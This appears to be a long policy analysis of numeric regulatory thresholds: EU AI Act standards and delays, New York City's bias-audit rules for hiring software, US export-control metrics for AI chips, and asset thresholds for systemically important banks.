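Even a criterion with exact numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. The chatbot's operators reviewed 50 of its 12,000 answers a day, which Paul and Nandy judged far too few to detect a 5 percent deviation in quality with 95 percent confidence. Reviewing 59 answers would be enough if "detect" means seeing at least one bad answer when 5 percent are bad, but the operators could need about 384 if it means estimating the share of bad answers to within 5 percentage points.

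### Late standards and postponed duties

The Commission requested the standards in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026. Part of the difficulty is technical. Standards are based on the assumption that independent laboratories can run the same test and get consistent results, but an AI model can give different outputs to the same input. Bisconti and Galisai propose that laboratories check whether measured properties, such as an error rate, stay within set limits.

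To save time, the standards bodies decided in 2025 to skip the formal vote on a standard if its enquiry was positive. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an "exceptional and temporary measure". Any comments from the enquiry would then have to wait for the next version of the standard.

The duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said that standards and guidelines should be in place first. "This is not about backing down from the rules," she said, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The trade association Leaseurope explains that the proposal tied the start of the duties to the availability of standards, with 2 December 2027 as the latest start date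 for the uses listed in Annex III.

Under the final regulation, the duties instead apply from fixed dates, 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation's preamble attributes the postponement to the late standards and to delays in setting up national authorities, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Banks, which use AI to assess borrowers, welcomed the extra time, according to Clancy's *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (2026).

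The first harmonised standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, while the others were still in development. It covers how a company organises its work, so it doesn't specify how accurate a provider's system must be. The comment period on the accuracy and robustness draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *prSRPS EN 18229-2:2025* (2025). The cybersecurity draft reached the enquiry stage only in May, and CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* lists January 2027 as its publication date. That would leave companies less than 11 months before the first deadline. The dates are fixed, so the duties will apply even if a standard is late again, and providers would then have to justify their own methods.

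The postponement also exempts some systems for longer than the delay. A system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. If a company started selling Detector A to private clinics in July 2028 and never significantly changed its design, the detector might never have to meet Article 15, though medical-device law would still apply.

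### Who should decide what is good enough

Critics of this system object that standards committees end up making value choices. If a committee required melanoma detectors to find at least 85 percent of cancers, it would be deciding how many missed cancers patients must accept. National standards bodies vote on the drafts. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* explains that seventeen partner and liaison organisations, including trade union and consumer groups, can comment on the drafts. Skipping the formal vote removes one opportunity to object. The European Ombudsman describes a complaint by people who had questioned the Commission about the transparency rules for CEN and CENELEC and the range of expertise on JTC 21.

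Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect the opposite problem with accuracy: the standard will probably specify how providers should select and validate metrics and what they should document, but leave the trade-offs to them and, ultimately, to the authorities that enforce the law. European standards usually don't address hard questions of value, and experts don't agree on acceptable error rates across so many uses. A company could therefore follow the procedure carefully, choose a β of 0.5 and sell Detector A.

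Bisconti and Galisai defend standards by arguing that a legal requirement stays a general principle until someone breaks it down into tasks and checks. Legislators can't do this for every product, and they would have to amend the law whenever a better test appeared. Without standards, each provider would devise its own proof of compliance, and assessors could hardly compare the results. They agree that a general standard can't set thresholds for every sector, because an error rate tolerable in content moderation could be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They propose adding sector-specific standards. A standard for clinical systems could set a minimum recall at a stated frequency of disease and require reliable confidence scores for each demographic group.

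This is a convincing case for letting specialists write the test methods, but less so for letting them set the thresholds, because a clinical committee would still be deciding how many missed cancers are acceptable. A legislature or health authority could make that decision without writing a test, for example by stating how many false alarms it would accept to avoid one missed melanoma. The committee could then choose the metric and the number of test cases needed to apply that decision. This would not completely separate the two roles, because technical decisions such as who belongs in the test group also affect which patients the system fails.

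## Hiring-bias audits in New York City

New York City specifies which number auditors must calculate when they test hiring software for bias, whereas European providers can still choose their own accuracy metrics. The city's *Local Law 144 of 2021* prohibits employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

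The law requires auditors to test for "disparate impact", which in American discrimination law means that a practice disadvantages a group, intentionally or not. It doesn't specify how to measure this. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) set a formula, after two drafts and two public hearings.

### The impact ratio

A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. The auditor compares it with the rate of the most successful group:

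Impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group

If 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women advance, the women's impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.60, or 0.75.

This comparison comes from guidelines that four federal agencies issued in August 1978, published as *Adoption by Four Agencies of Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978) by the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination. Under the "four-fifths rule", agencies "will generally" treat a selection rate below 80 percent of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (Code of Federal Regulations, 2013). A ratio of 0.75 is below that threshold, but under the guidelines the threshold is a rule of thumb. A smaller gap can count as evidence if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger gap may not count if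 it is based on very few people. An employer can also defend a low ratio by showing that its selection method is job-related and necessary for the business.

New York's auditors calculate the ratio for men and women, for seven categories of race and ethnicity, and for each combination of sex and race. The combinations matter because a tool can disadvantage people in one of them even when the separate results for sex and race look fine, as in this invented example.

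| Group | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 110 of 200 | 55% | 1.00 |
| All women | 100 of 200 | 50% | 0.91 |
| All white applicants | 110 of 200 | 55% | 1.00 |
| All Black applicants | 100 of 200 | 50% | 0.91 |
| White men | 50 of 100 | 50% | 0.83 |
| White women | 60 of 100 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black men | 60 of 100 | 60% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 40 of 100 | 40% | 0.67 |

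By the four-fifths rule, the tool passes on sex and on race but fails for Black women.

Some tools give each candidate a score and leave the employer to choose a cut-off. For these, the auditor uses a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 55 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women score above the median, the women's ratio is 0.45 divided by 0.55, or 0.82.

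The scoring rate ignores how far above the median people score. Suppose half of the men score 90 and half score 10, while half of the women score 51 and half score 49. Half of each group is above the median, so the ratio is a perfect 1.00, but an employer that interviews the top quarter will see only men. Holistic AI, which audits AI systems, warned in a comment on the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* that the metric could be misleading when the distribution of scores has two peaks, but the department kept it.

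### Disclosure without a passing score

The city adopted the ratio but not the 80 percent threshold. Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to act on audit results, according to the department's guidance, quoted in Mondaq's *New York City Releases New Guidance* (2023). In one example from the department's rule, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.82 for women, 0.58 for white applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish those figures and keep using the tool. But an employer would break the law by using a tool whose last audit was 13 months old, even if its ratio was 1.00 for every group.

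Any penalty for the bias itself has to come from other laws. In December 2025, New York State added disparate impact to its discrimination law, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. President Trump, by contrast, ordered federal agencies in April 2025 to give disparate-impact cases low priority. A rejected applicant could still use a low published ratio as evidence in a state claim, which gives employers a reason to fix a biased tool but also to avoid publishing the ratio.

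### Whose applicants the ratio describes

The department's rule also contains an example of a tool that screens CVs. The tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them the lowest ratio in the example, 0.789. If it had selected one more, their ratio would have been 0.90. The rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 percent of the data, if they explain why and still publish the category's number of applicants and selection rate. This avoids drawing conclusions from a few people, but the smallest groups may never get a ratio.

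The CV example also appears to contain a mistake. The table for race lists 204 selections among 408 Hispanic or Latino applicants, a ratio of 0.97. The table that combines race with sex lists 172 among 395, which would make the ratio 0.84, and only these figures add up to the totals for men and women. Nobody could have found the discrepancy from the ratios alone, which is a good reason to make employers publish the counts and rates too.

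Another 250 people in the example have no recorded sex or race, so the calculation excludes them. The department doesn't let auditors guess the missing data, for instance from applicants' names. If many people decline to answer, the ratio may be based on an unrepresentative group.

Vendors often sell the same tool to many employers, and an auditor may combine those employers' data. An employer can rely on the combined result if it contributed its own data or has never used the tool. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) objects that the department's example appears to merge different jobs, and even different employers, although existing employment standards consider adverse impact separately for each position. The invented figures below show what merging can hide.

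| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse jobs | 160 of 200 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Office jobs | 60 of 300 (20%) | 30 of 200 (15%) | 0.75 |
| Combined | 220 of 500 (44%) | 210 of 500 (42%) | 0.95 |

The tool selects a smaller share of women than men in both kinds of job. The combined rates look nearly equal because more women applied for the warehouse jobs, where the tool selects most applicants.

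### Employers decide whether the law covers them

Local Law 144 applies only to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the department's rule, a tool meets this description only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions based on other factors, including human judgement.

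If an employer gives the tool's score 40 percent of the weight, an interview 35 percent and a written test 25 percent, the law covers the tool. It no longer does if the employer changes the weights to 30, 35 and 35 percent, although the score could still determine who gets the job. Many employers don't assign weights. A recruiter looks at a ranking and a CV and forms an impression, and nobody outside the company can tell how much the ranking mattered.

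The question is harder when an employer receives many applications. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital group, told the department that it had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in one year and needed data analytics to process them. If a recruiter at an employer of that size opened only the highest-ranked applications, the software alone would have rejected everyone else, which seems to fit the first situation in the rule. But the employer could answer that its recruiters were free to open any application.

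Each employer makes this judgement itself and doesn't have to report it to the city. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 uses a broader test, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law covers tools whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, so a tool could be covered even if an interview carried more weight than its score. It requires employers to notify applicants and employees but does not require a bias audit.

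### What 391 employers published

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators look for the required documents as a job applicant might. The investigators found audit reports from 18 of 391 employers (4.6 percent) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3 percent).

These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law. An employer with no published audit may not use a hiring tool, may believe its tool falls outside the law's definition, or may be ignoring its duties. The researchers call this ambiguity "null compliance". It is a more basic failure than a low compliance rate, because nobody can calculate the rate without knowing how many employers the law covers.

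Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been that unbiased, but employers with worse results had more reason to stop using the tool or decide that the law didn't cover it. The published ratios are therefore a poor measure of bias in the city's hiring software.

### The Comptroller's audit

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. The auditors interviewed officials, reviewed procedures and records, and made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for complaints. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that 75 percent of the test calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*,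 by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer. Timko and Schmidt work for a consultancy that sells bias audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.

The Comptroller's staff also repeated the department's review of 32 companies. The department had found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller found at least 17 potential ones, on matters such as the auditor's independence, the data and methods, and how the company published the results. The department might have had an answer to some of these. All 32 companies had published audits, so the comparison shows how well the department checked published audits and reveals little about companies that published none.

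The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited. It had received very few complaints, but that is weak evidence that employers comply, because applicants are unlikely to complain about a tool if the employer fails to send the notice telling them about it.

The fines are substantial only if violations are detected. The maximum is $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. An employer that used an unaudited tool on 250 working days could owe up to $374,000. If the chance of detection were 1 in 100, the expected fine would be at most $3,740, possibly less than the price of an audit.

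The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical experts, but declined to study why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations without complaints. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, the department's new commissioner, has since created a division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. They could look for unreported tools, though they would still have to find out how each employer uses its software.

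### What better enforcement would not fix

Even if every employer in the city published an honest audit, the ratio would leave out much of what makes a hiring tool unfair. It doesn't measure whether the tool identifies people who can do the job. A program that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1.00 for every large group. A fair test of a skill the job requires could have a low ratio because fewer people in one group had been trained in it. Discrimination law distinguishes these cases based on whether the selection method is relevant to the job, which the audit isn't required to assess.

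Age and disability aren't in the calculation either, although federal law protects both. A tool that rejected every applicant over 50 could get a perfect score if older applicants were equally common in each category of sex and race. Mondaq's *Guidance For Employers on Algorithmic Discrimination In New Jersey* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, in which a man who says he applied for more than 100 jobs alleges that a company's screening software discriminated against him based on race, age and disability. A New York audit would address only the allegation about race.

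The city could add age bands without changing the formula. Disability would be harder to add, because many applicants don't disclose a disability and a single category would combine people whom software affects in different ways. A video-interview tool might give lower scores to applicants who stammer but score wheelchair users normally, and an average across both groups could hide the problem. The ratio's construct validity is limited because it measures only one part of discrimination.

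These omissions are separate from the failures of scope and enforcement. Adding age to the formula would not have made more employers in the 2024 study publish anything, and answering every complaint promptly would not have shown whether a tool's scores were related to the job.

### The case for a simple ratio

The ratio's main advantage is that an auditor can calculate it without examining the software, using only the number of applicants in each group and the tool's decisions or scores. A vendor can therefore keep its model secret. Employment lawyers have known the formula since 1978, and two auditors with the same data should get the same answer. The city might still have no audits if it had waited for agreement on how to measure fairness or how accurate a hiring tool should be.

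Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe the law's tests as a minimum set. Their company turned the tests into software that helps employers comply, which would have been much harder if the law had required only "fairness". The paper also reports problems with the ratios, the reliability of the data and the range of groups covered. The formula is fixed, but the rules leave auditors to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out.

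Local Law 144 doesn't require employers to audit their recruiters, although they could calculate the same ratio for recruiters' decisions as for software. Another argument for the law is that it makes software more open to inspection than the recruiters it replaces. One public comment on the draft rule complained that recruiters reject people after looking at a CV for ten seconds and keep no record of why. But if an employer drops a tool because of a low ratio and goes back to equally biased recruiters, the bias continues and the audits stop.

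The defence is sound as far as the formula goes, because a crude published figure is more useful than none and the rule lets auditors do more. But it doesn't justify letting employers decide privately whether to produce the figure. The city could keep the ratio and also require larger employers to declare which hiring tools they use and why any of them fall outside the law. These declarations wouldn't show whether the tools are biased, but they would give the department a list to check and let researchers calculate a compliance rate.

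## Defining an "advanced chip" for export control

Whether New York's hiring law covers a tool depends on how the employer uses it, which outsiders can't see. American export controls on AI chips face a similar difficulty, because the same chip can train a shopping assistant or a military model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the US Department of Commerce, therefore relies mainly on measurements of the chip. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), BIS said it wanted to limit China's use of advanced computing for weapons design, military decision-making and surveillance. It added that China's merging of civilian and military industry makes it hard to tell which goods are meant for restricted uses.

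Chip data sheets don't list military advantage, so BIS had to choose technical specifications as a proxy for it. It has revised these criteria twice since 2022, and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, has repeatedly designed products to stay within the limits.

### The 2022 rule and the A800

The October 2022 rule required a licence for chips that met two criteria. Their processing performance, measured as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers involved, had to reach 4,800. They also had to be able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more, counting both directions. This rate excluded traffic to volatile memory, which holds data while a chip computes (ArentFox Schiff, *Summary of ECCN Changes*, 2022). BIS reviewed most applications for China under a presumption of denial, meaning it would normally refuse them.

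Considering the transfer rate made technical sense because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, and slow links leave fast processors idle. But the rule covered only chips that met both criteria, so a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing whichever one affected performance less.

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, and multiplying 312 by the bit length gives 4,992. Its links run at 600 GB/s, so it met both criteria. Within about a month, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processor, but its links were cut to 400 GB/s. Nvidia later produced the H800 by making the same change to the newer H100. The rule also covered chips that were "programmable" to reach 600 GB/s, so a software limit that buyers could remove would not have exempted a chip.

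### The 2023 rule and the H20

A year later, BIS dropped the transfer rate and kept the performance threshold, as The National Law Review (2023) explains. It also replaced the old calculation with a more precisely defined one, total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = T × b

T is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations per second, and b is the bit length of the numbers it works on. Multiplying by b makes different formats comparable, since a chip can typically perform twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If the formats give different results, the highest result applies.

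The H100 performs 989.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. That is more than three times the threshold of 4,800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 148 trillion, for a TPP of 2,368.

BIS also introduced performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. According to *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China’s Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, the purpose was to stop buyers from combining many small chips to match a restricted one. The A100 has an area of about 826 square millimetres and a density of 6.0. If a company divided it into three smaller chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664 but the same density, so the rule would still cover them. The rule would not cover four smaller chips, because each would have a TPP of 1,248 and the density test applies only to chips with a TPP of at least 1,600.

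Covington's *U.S. Expands October 7, 2022 Export Controls Restrictions on Advanced Computing* (2023) describes two categories, one for the most powerful data-centre chips and one for weaker chips that could still train large AI systems. Export Compliance Daily and Mondaq give the thresholds.

| Category | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| Most powerful | 4,800 or more | Any |
| Most powerful | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
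| Less powerful | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 |
| Less powerful | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 |

A chip now needed a licence if it met any one of these conditions, so Nvidia could no longer avoid the requirement by changing a single feature. The H20 had to meet none of them. Its TPP is 1.3 percent below the 2,400 threshold. It uses the same die as the H100, with an area of about 814 square millimetres, so its performance density (TPP divided by die area) is 2.9, below the 3.2 threshold.

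| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | 2022 criteria | 2023 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Permitted | Restricted |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Permitted | Permitted |

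The H20's links are as fast as the H100's, because the transfer rate no longer mattered.

The rule also excluded some chips for computer games, according to Baker McKenzie. That exclusion depends partly on whether the manufacturer designed or marketed a chip for data centres, which its performance figures can't show. The exclusion doesn't apply at a TPP of 4,800 or more, so the rule covered Nvidia's fastest gaming card, the RTX 4090. Nvidia responded with a slightly slower version for China.

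### Why memory bandwidth matters

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip moves data between its processor and its memory. A language model produces an answer one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory. For a single user, this sets a maximum speed:

Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the parameters

Suppose a model has 70 billion parameters, uses all of them for every token and stores each in one byte, so they take up 70 gigabytes.

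| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per second that memory bandwidth allows for one user | 48 | 57 |
| Tokens per second that processing speed allows | 14,100 | 2,100 |

The H20 has 15 percent of the H100's TPP but can answer a single user about a fifth faster. The H100's extra processing power helps when a chip handles many requests together, because the chip can read the parameters once and use them for every request. In this simplified calculation, the H20 reaches its processing limit at about 37 simultaneous requests and the H100 at about 295. The H100 is also much better for training, which processes many tokens together. Long answers reduce the H100's advantage because the chip must also read a separate record of each conversation.

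Neither of the first two rules measured this property. The 2022 transfer rate excluded memory traffic, and the 2023 rule had no transfer rate at all. Export Compliance Daily quotes BIS as saying in 2023 that it wanted to catch chips "still useful for training advanced AI", and TPP is a reasonable measure for that purpose. Running models became more important later, as developers began using much more compute for each answer.

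In December 2024, BIS restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory sold as a separate product, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*. The restriction made it harder for Chinese companies to build chips like the H20, but Nvidia could still sell them the H20 with the memory already installed.

### Two reversals in 2025

The Trump administration halted H20 sales in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later (Becher, 2025, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). Nvidia told investors that the April restriction also covered any chip matching the H20's memory bandwidth or transfer rate. BIS had therefore begun to regulate bandwidth, but through a licence requirement sent to Nvidia, with the H20 as the threshold.

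In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences, according to The Independent's *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*. The published thresholds for TPP and density stayed the same throughout. A Chinese customer could therefore calculate that the H20 was below them and still not know whether Nvidia could deliver it.

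The administration also abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, a much broader rule that BIS had issued in January 2025 under President Biden. The rule would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights (a model's trained parameters). Anyone who obtains a model's weights can run it without the chips needed to train it, so controls on chips alone leave a gap.

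BIS used training compute to decide which model weights to control. The threshold was 10^26 operations, the same figure as in the American frontier AI laws, and it applied only to models whose weights weren't already public.

Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. That month, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule, including the entry on model weights, until 19 November 2026.

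### The limits for the H200

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a published limit on memory bandwidth as part of a decision to allow more exports. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some chips going to China and Macau. A chip qualifies for this review if its total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its total memory bandwidth is below 6,500 GB/s.

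The main beneficiary was Nvidia's H200, which has the same processor as the H100 but faster memory. *BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, gives the H200's TPP as 15,832 and its memory bandwidth as 4,800 GB/s, about three-quarters of each limit. AMD's MI325X has a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. BIS named both chips in the rule, so it probably chose the limits to fit products it had already decided to consider. The approval did not cover Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

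A designer could keep a chip below the memory bandwidth limit of 6,500 GB/s by connecting some of its memory through the chip's external links. The definition of memory bandwidth allows traffic to that memory to count as "interconnect bandwidth" instead. The exporter must report interconnect bandwidth, and although the rule sets no maximum for it, BIS could still refuse the licence.

Other conditions make it harder to design a chip specifically for the Chinese market. The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. For each product, the total processing performance a company exports to China and Macau also can't exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia made a new version only for China, that version would have no American sales, so its export quota would be zero.

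An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, so BIS doesn't have to rely on the manufacturer's figures. The exporter must also certify that the sales won't delay American orders and that the chips aren't for military use. To support the military-use claim, the exporter must describe how the buyer will screen remote users. The chip's performance determines only whether BIS will consider the application, and officials still have to judge the buyer.

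### What applies now

By December 2026, separate measures governed chips, access to them and the models they train.

| Question | Current measure |
|---|---|
| Does a chip need a licence for China? | The 2023 thresholds for TPP and performance density |
| Will BIS review the application case by case? | TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s, plus the other conditions |
| Does supplying a foreign data centre that serves Chinese companies need a licence? | Yes, if those companies get access to more than 12 million TPP in total |
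| Does training compute determine whether model weights need a licence? | No |

The limit on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026. It covers companies with headquarters or a parent company in Macau or in a group of countries under American arms embargoes that includes China. It also applies if a data centre starts serving such companies after it receives the chips. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Morrison Foerster's list of the rule's changes doesn't include the January policy on the H200, so that policy presumably still applies.

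Twelve million TPP equals about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40 percent utilisation, those chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 operations and more than ten years to perform 10^26. The limit is therefore far below what a developer needs to train a leading model in a reasonable time.

The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that capacity across "linked data centers" counts toward a single limit. A Chinese company could apparently still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected sites. It could use those 7,000 chips to answer customers' questions, but combining them for one large training run would require linking the sites, which would exceed the limit.

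### How much the permitted chips helped

DeepSeek-V3 provides the clearest evidence that a permitted chip could train a strong model. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about two months, and the model outscored GPT-4o in the Joint Research Centre's benchmark study. The H800 kept all of the H100's processing speed but had slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers therefore had to design the training software around communication limits and reserve 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data. Their work made up for much of the lost link speed.

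The H20 is much less useful for training than the H200. At 40 percent utilisation, 10,000 H20s would need about six and a half months to perform 10^25 operations, compared with about a month for 10,000 H200s. The H20's benefit to Chinese developers is harder to measure because it is best at running trained models, and companies rarely disclose which chips they use to serve users.

Saif Khan, a technology official in the Biden White House, estimated that the January rule would allow about two million Nvidia H200 chips into China, equal to the computing power of a typical leading American AI company (The News International, *US formally approves Nvidia H200 chip exports to China*). But in July, a senior commerce official told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

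Sales then increased, and Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, enough to train a model that reaches the EU's threshold for systemic risk in a month. In November, Nvidia announced that it had stopped these shipments, without explaining why. Chinese buyers faced import restrictions as well as American thresholds. Their government was limiting imports to encourage the use of domestic chips, and about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China.

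Chinese companies could also rent restricted chips in other countries. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that remote access supplied 24 percent of China's AI computing power. If the estimate is roughly right, controlling only chip shipments left a large gap, however well BIS chose its metrics.

### Evasion or evidence that the limit works?

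Critics of fixed thresholds can point to the A800, which appeared within about a month of the first rule and remained legal for about a year. This is close to what Goodhart's law predicts. Defenders can answer that Nvidia designed a slower chip only because the limit forced it to. Both points are accurate, so the existence of such a chip can't settle whether a threshold works. A more useful measure is how much the manufacturer had to reduce the capability that worried the government.

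By that test, the 2022 rule did poorly. The H800 had less than half of the H100's transfer rate but the same processing speed, and DeepSeek could still train a leading model with it. The 2023 rule did better, because the H20 had only 15 percent of the H100's processing speed. This seriously limited training but only weakly limited running models. Since armed forces would also need to run models, the rule met its narrower aim of restricting training better than its original aim of denying China a military advantage.

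The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can correct a badly chosen metric faster than most regulators because it doesn't have to publish a proposal and wait for comments. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) argues that a six-month delay to the first rule would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Frequent changes also have drawbacks. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could fully understand the 2022 rule. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculations.

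More discretion would make it harder to design a chip around the rules, since officials could refuse one that technically complied. But the H20 also shows the drawback of discretion, since its legal status changed twice within months and the revenue agreement gave the government a financial interest in approving sales.

No metric can settle how much computing power China should be allowed to buy. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress in December that a complete ban would encourage China to develop its own chips, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026). Nvidia would profit from the sales, and critics doubt that selling the chips would make China dependent on American technology. If Congress accepted Huang's argument, the limit would have to stay above what Chinese manufacturers can offer and rise as their chips improve.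 Analysts quoted in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, say domestic chips can already handle many of the tasks for which companies wanted Nvidia's H200. If the aim is instead to restrict China's total computing power, a rise in Chinese production is a reason to keep the limit low.

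## Asset thresholds for systemically important banks

American bank regulators have used numbers to define "systemic" since 2010, long before export officials began measuring AI chips. In banking, systemic risk is the risk that one firm's failure damages the financial system. Nobody can observe this in a bank that is still open, so Congress used size as a proxy. After the global financial crisis, it passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which required the Federal Reserve to set stricter rules for bank holding companies (companies that own banks) with at least $50 billion in total assets. Total assets are everything a company owns, mainly loans, securities and cash. According to the Federal Reserve, the rules covered capital, liquidity (having enough cash or easily sold assets to pay customers who withdraw money), stress tests and plans for an orderly wind-up.

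In 2018 Congress raised the general threshold to $250 billion in assets but let the Federal Reserve apply the rules to companies with between $100 billion and $250 billion. The following year the Federal Reserve created four categories, which the Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks* (2026) describes.

| Category | Main condition | Examples of requirements |
|---|---|---|
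| IV | $100 billion to below $250 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every two years |
| III | $250 billion to below $700 billion | Federal Reserve stress test every year; stricter liquidity rules |
| II | $700 billion or more | Capital must reflect unrealised gains and losses on some securities |
| I | American banks that count as globally systemic | Extra capital on top of the other rules |

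A smaller bank can move up a category because of other risk indicators, such as international activity or reliance on short-term funding from financial markets, but total assets are the main factor for most banks.

### The failure of Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology companies and their investors. Its parent company tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as these customers deposited money they had raised. It put much of that money into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023, the parent announced that it had lost $1.8 billion selling securities. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected another $100 billion in withdrawals the day after, when California regulators closed the bank. The parent had about $212 billion in assets, which put it in Category IV.

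Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve published a review of the failure. It blamed the bank's management and directors first, then its own supervisors, who had been slow to see the problems and to make the bank fix them. It also blamed the lighter rules, which had created "a weaker regulatory framework" for a firm like SVB.

The review estimated how the bank would have done under the old rules. One of them was the liquidity coverage ratio:

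Ratio = easily sold, high-quality assets / net cash outflow expected in 30 days of stress

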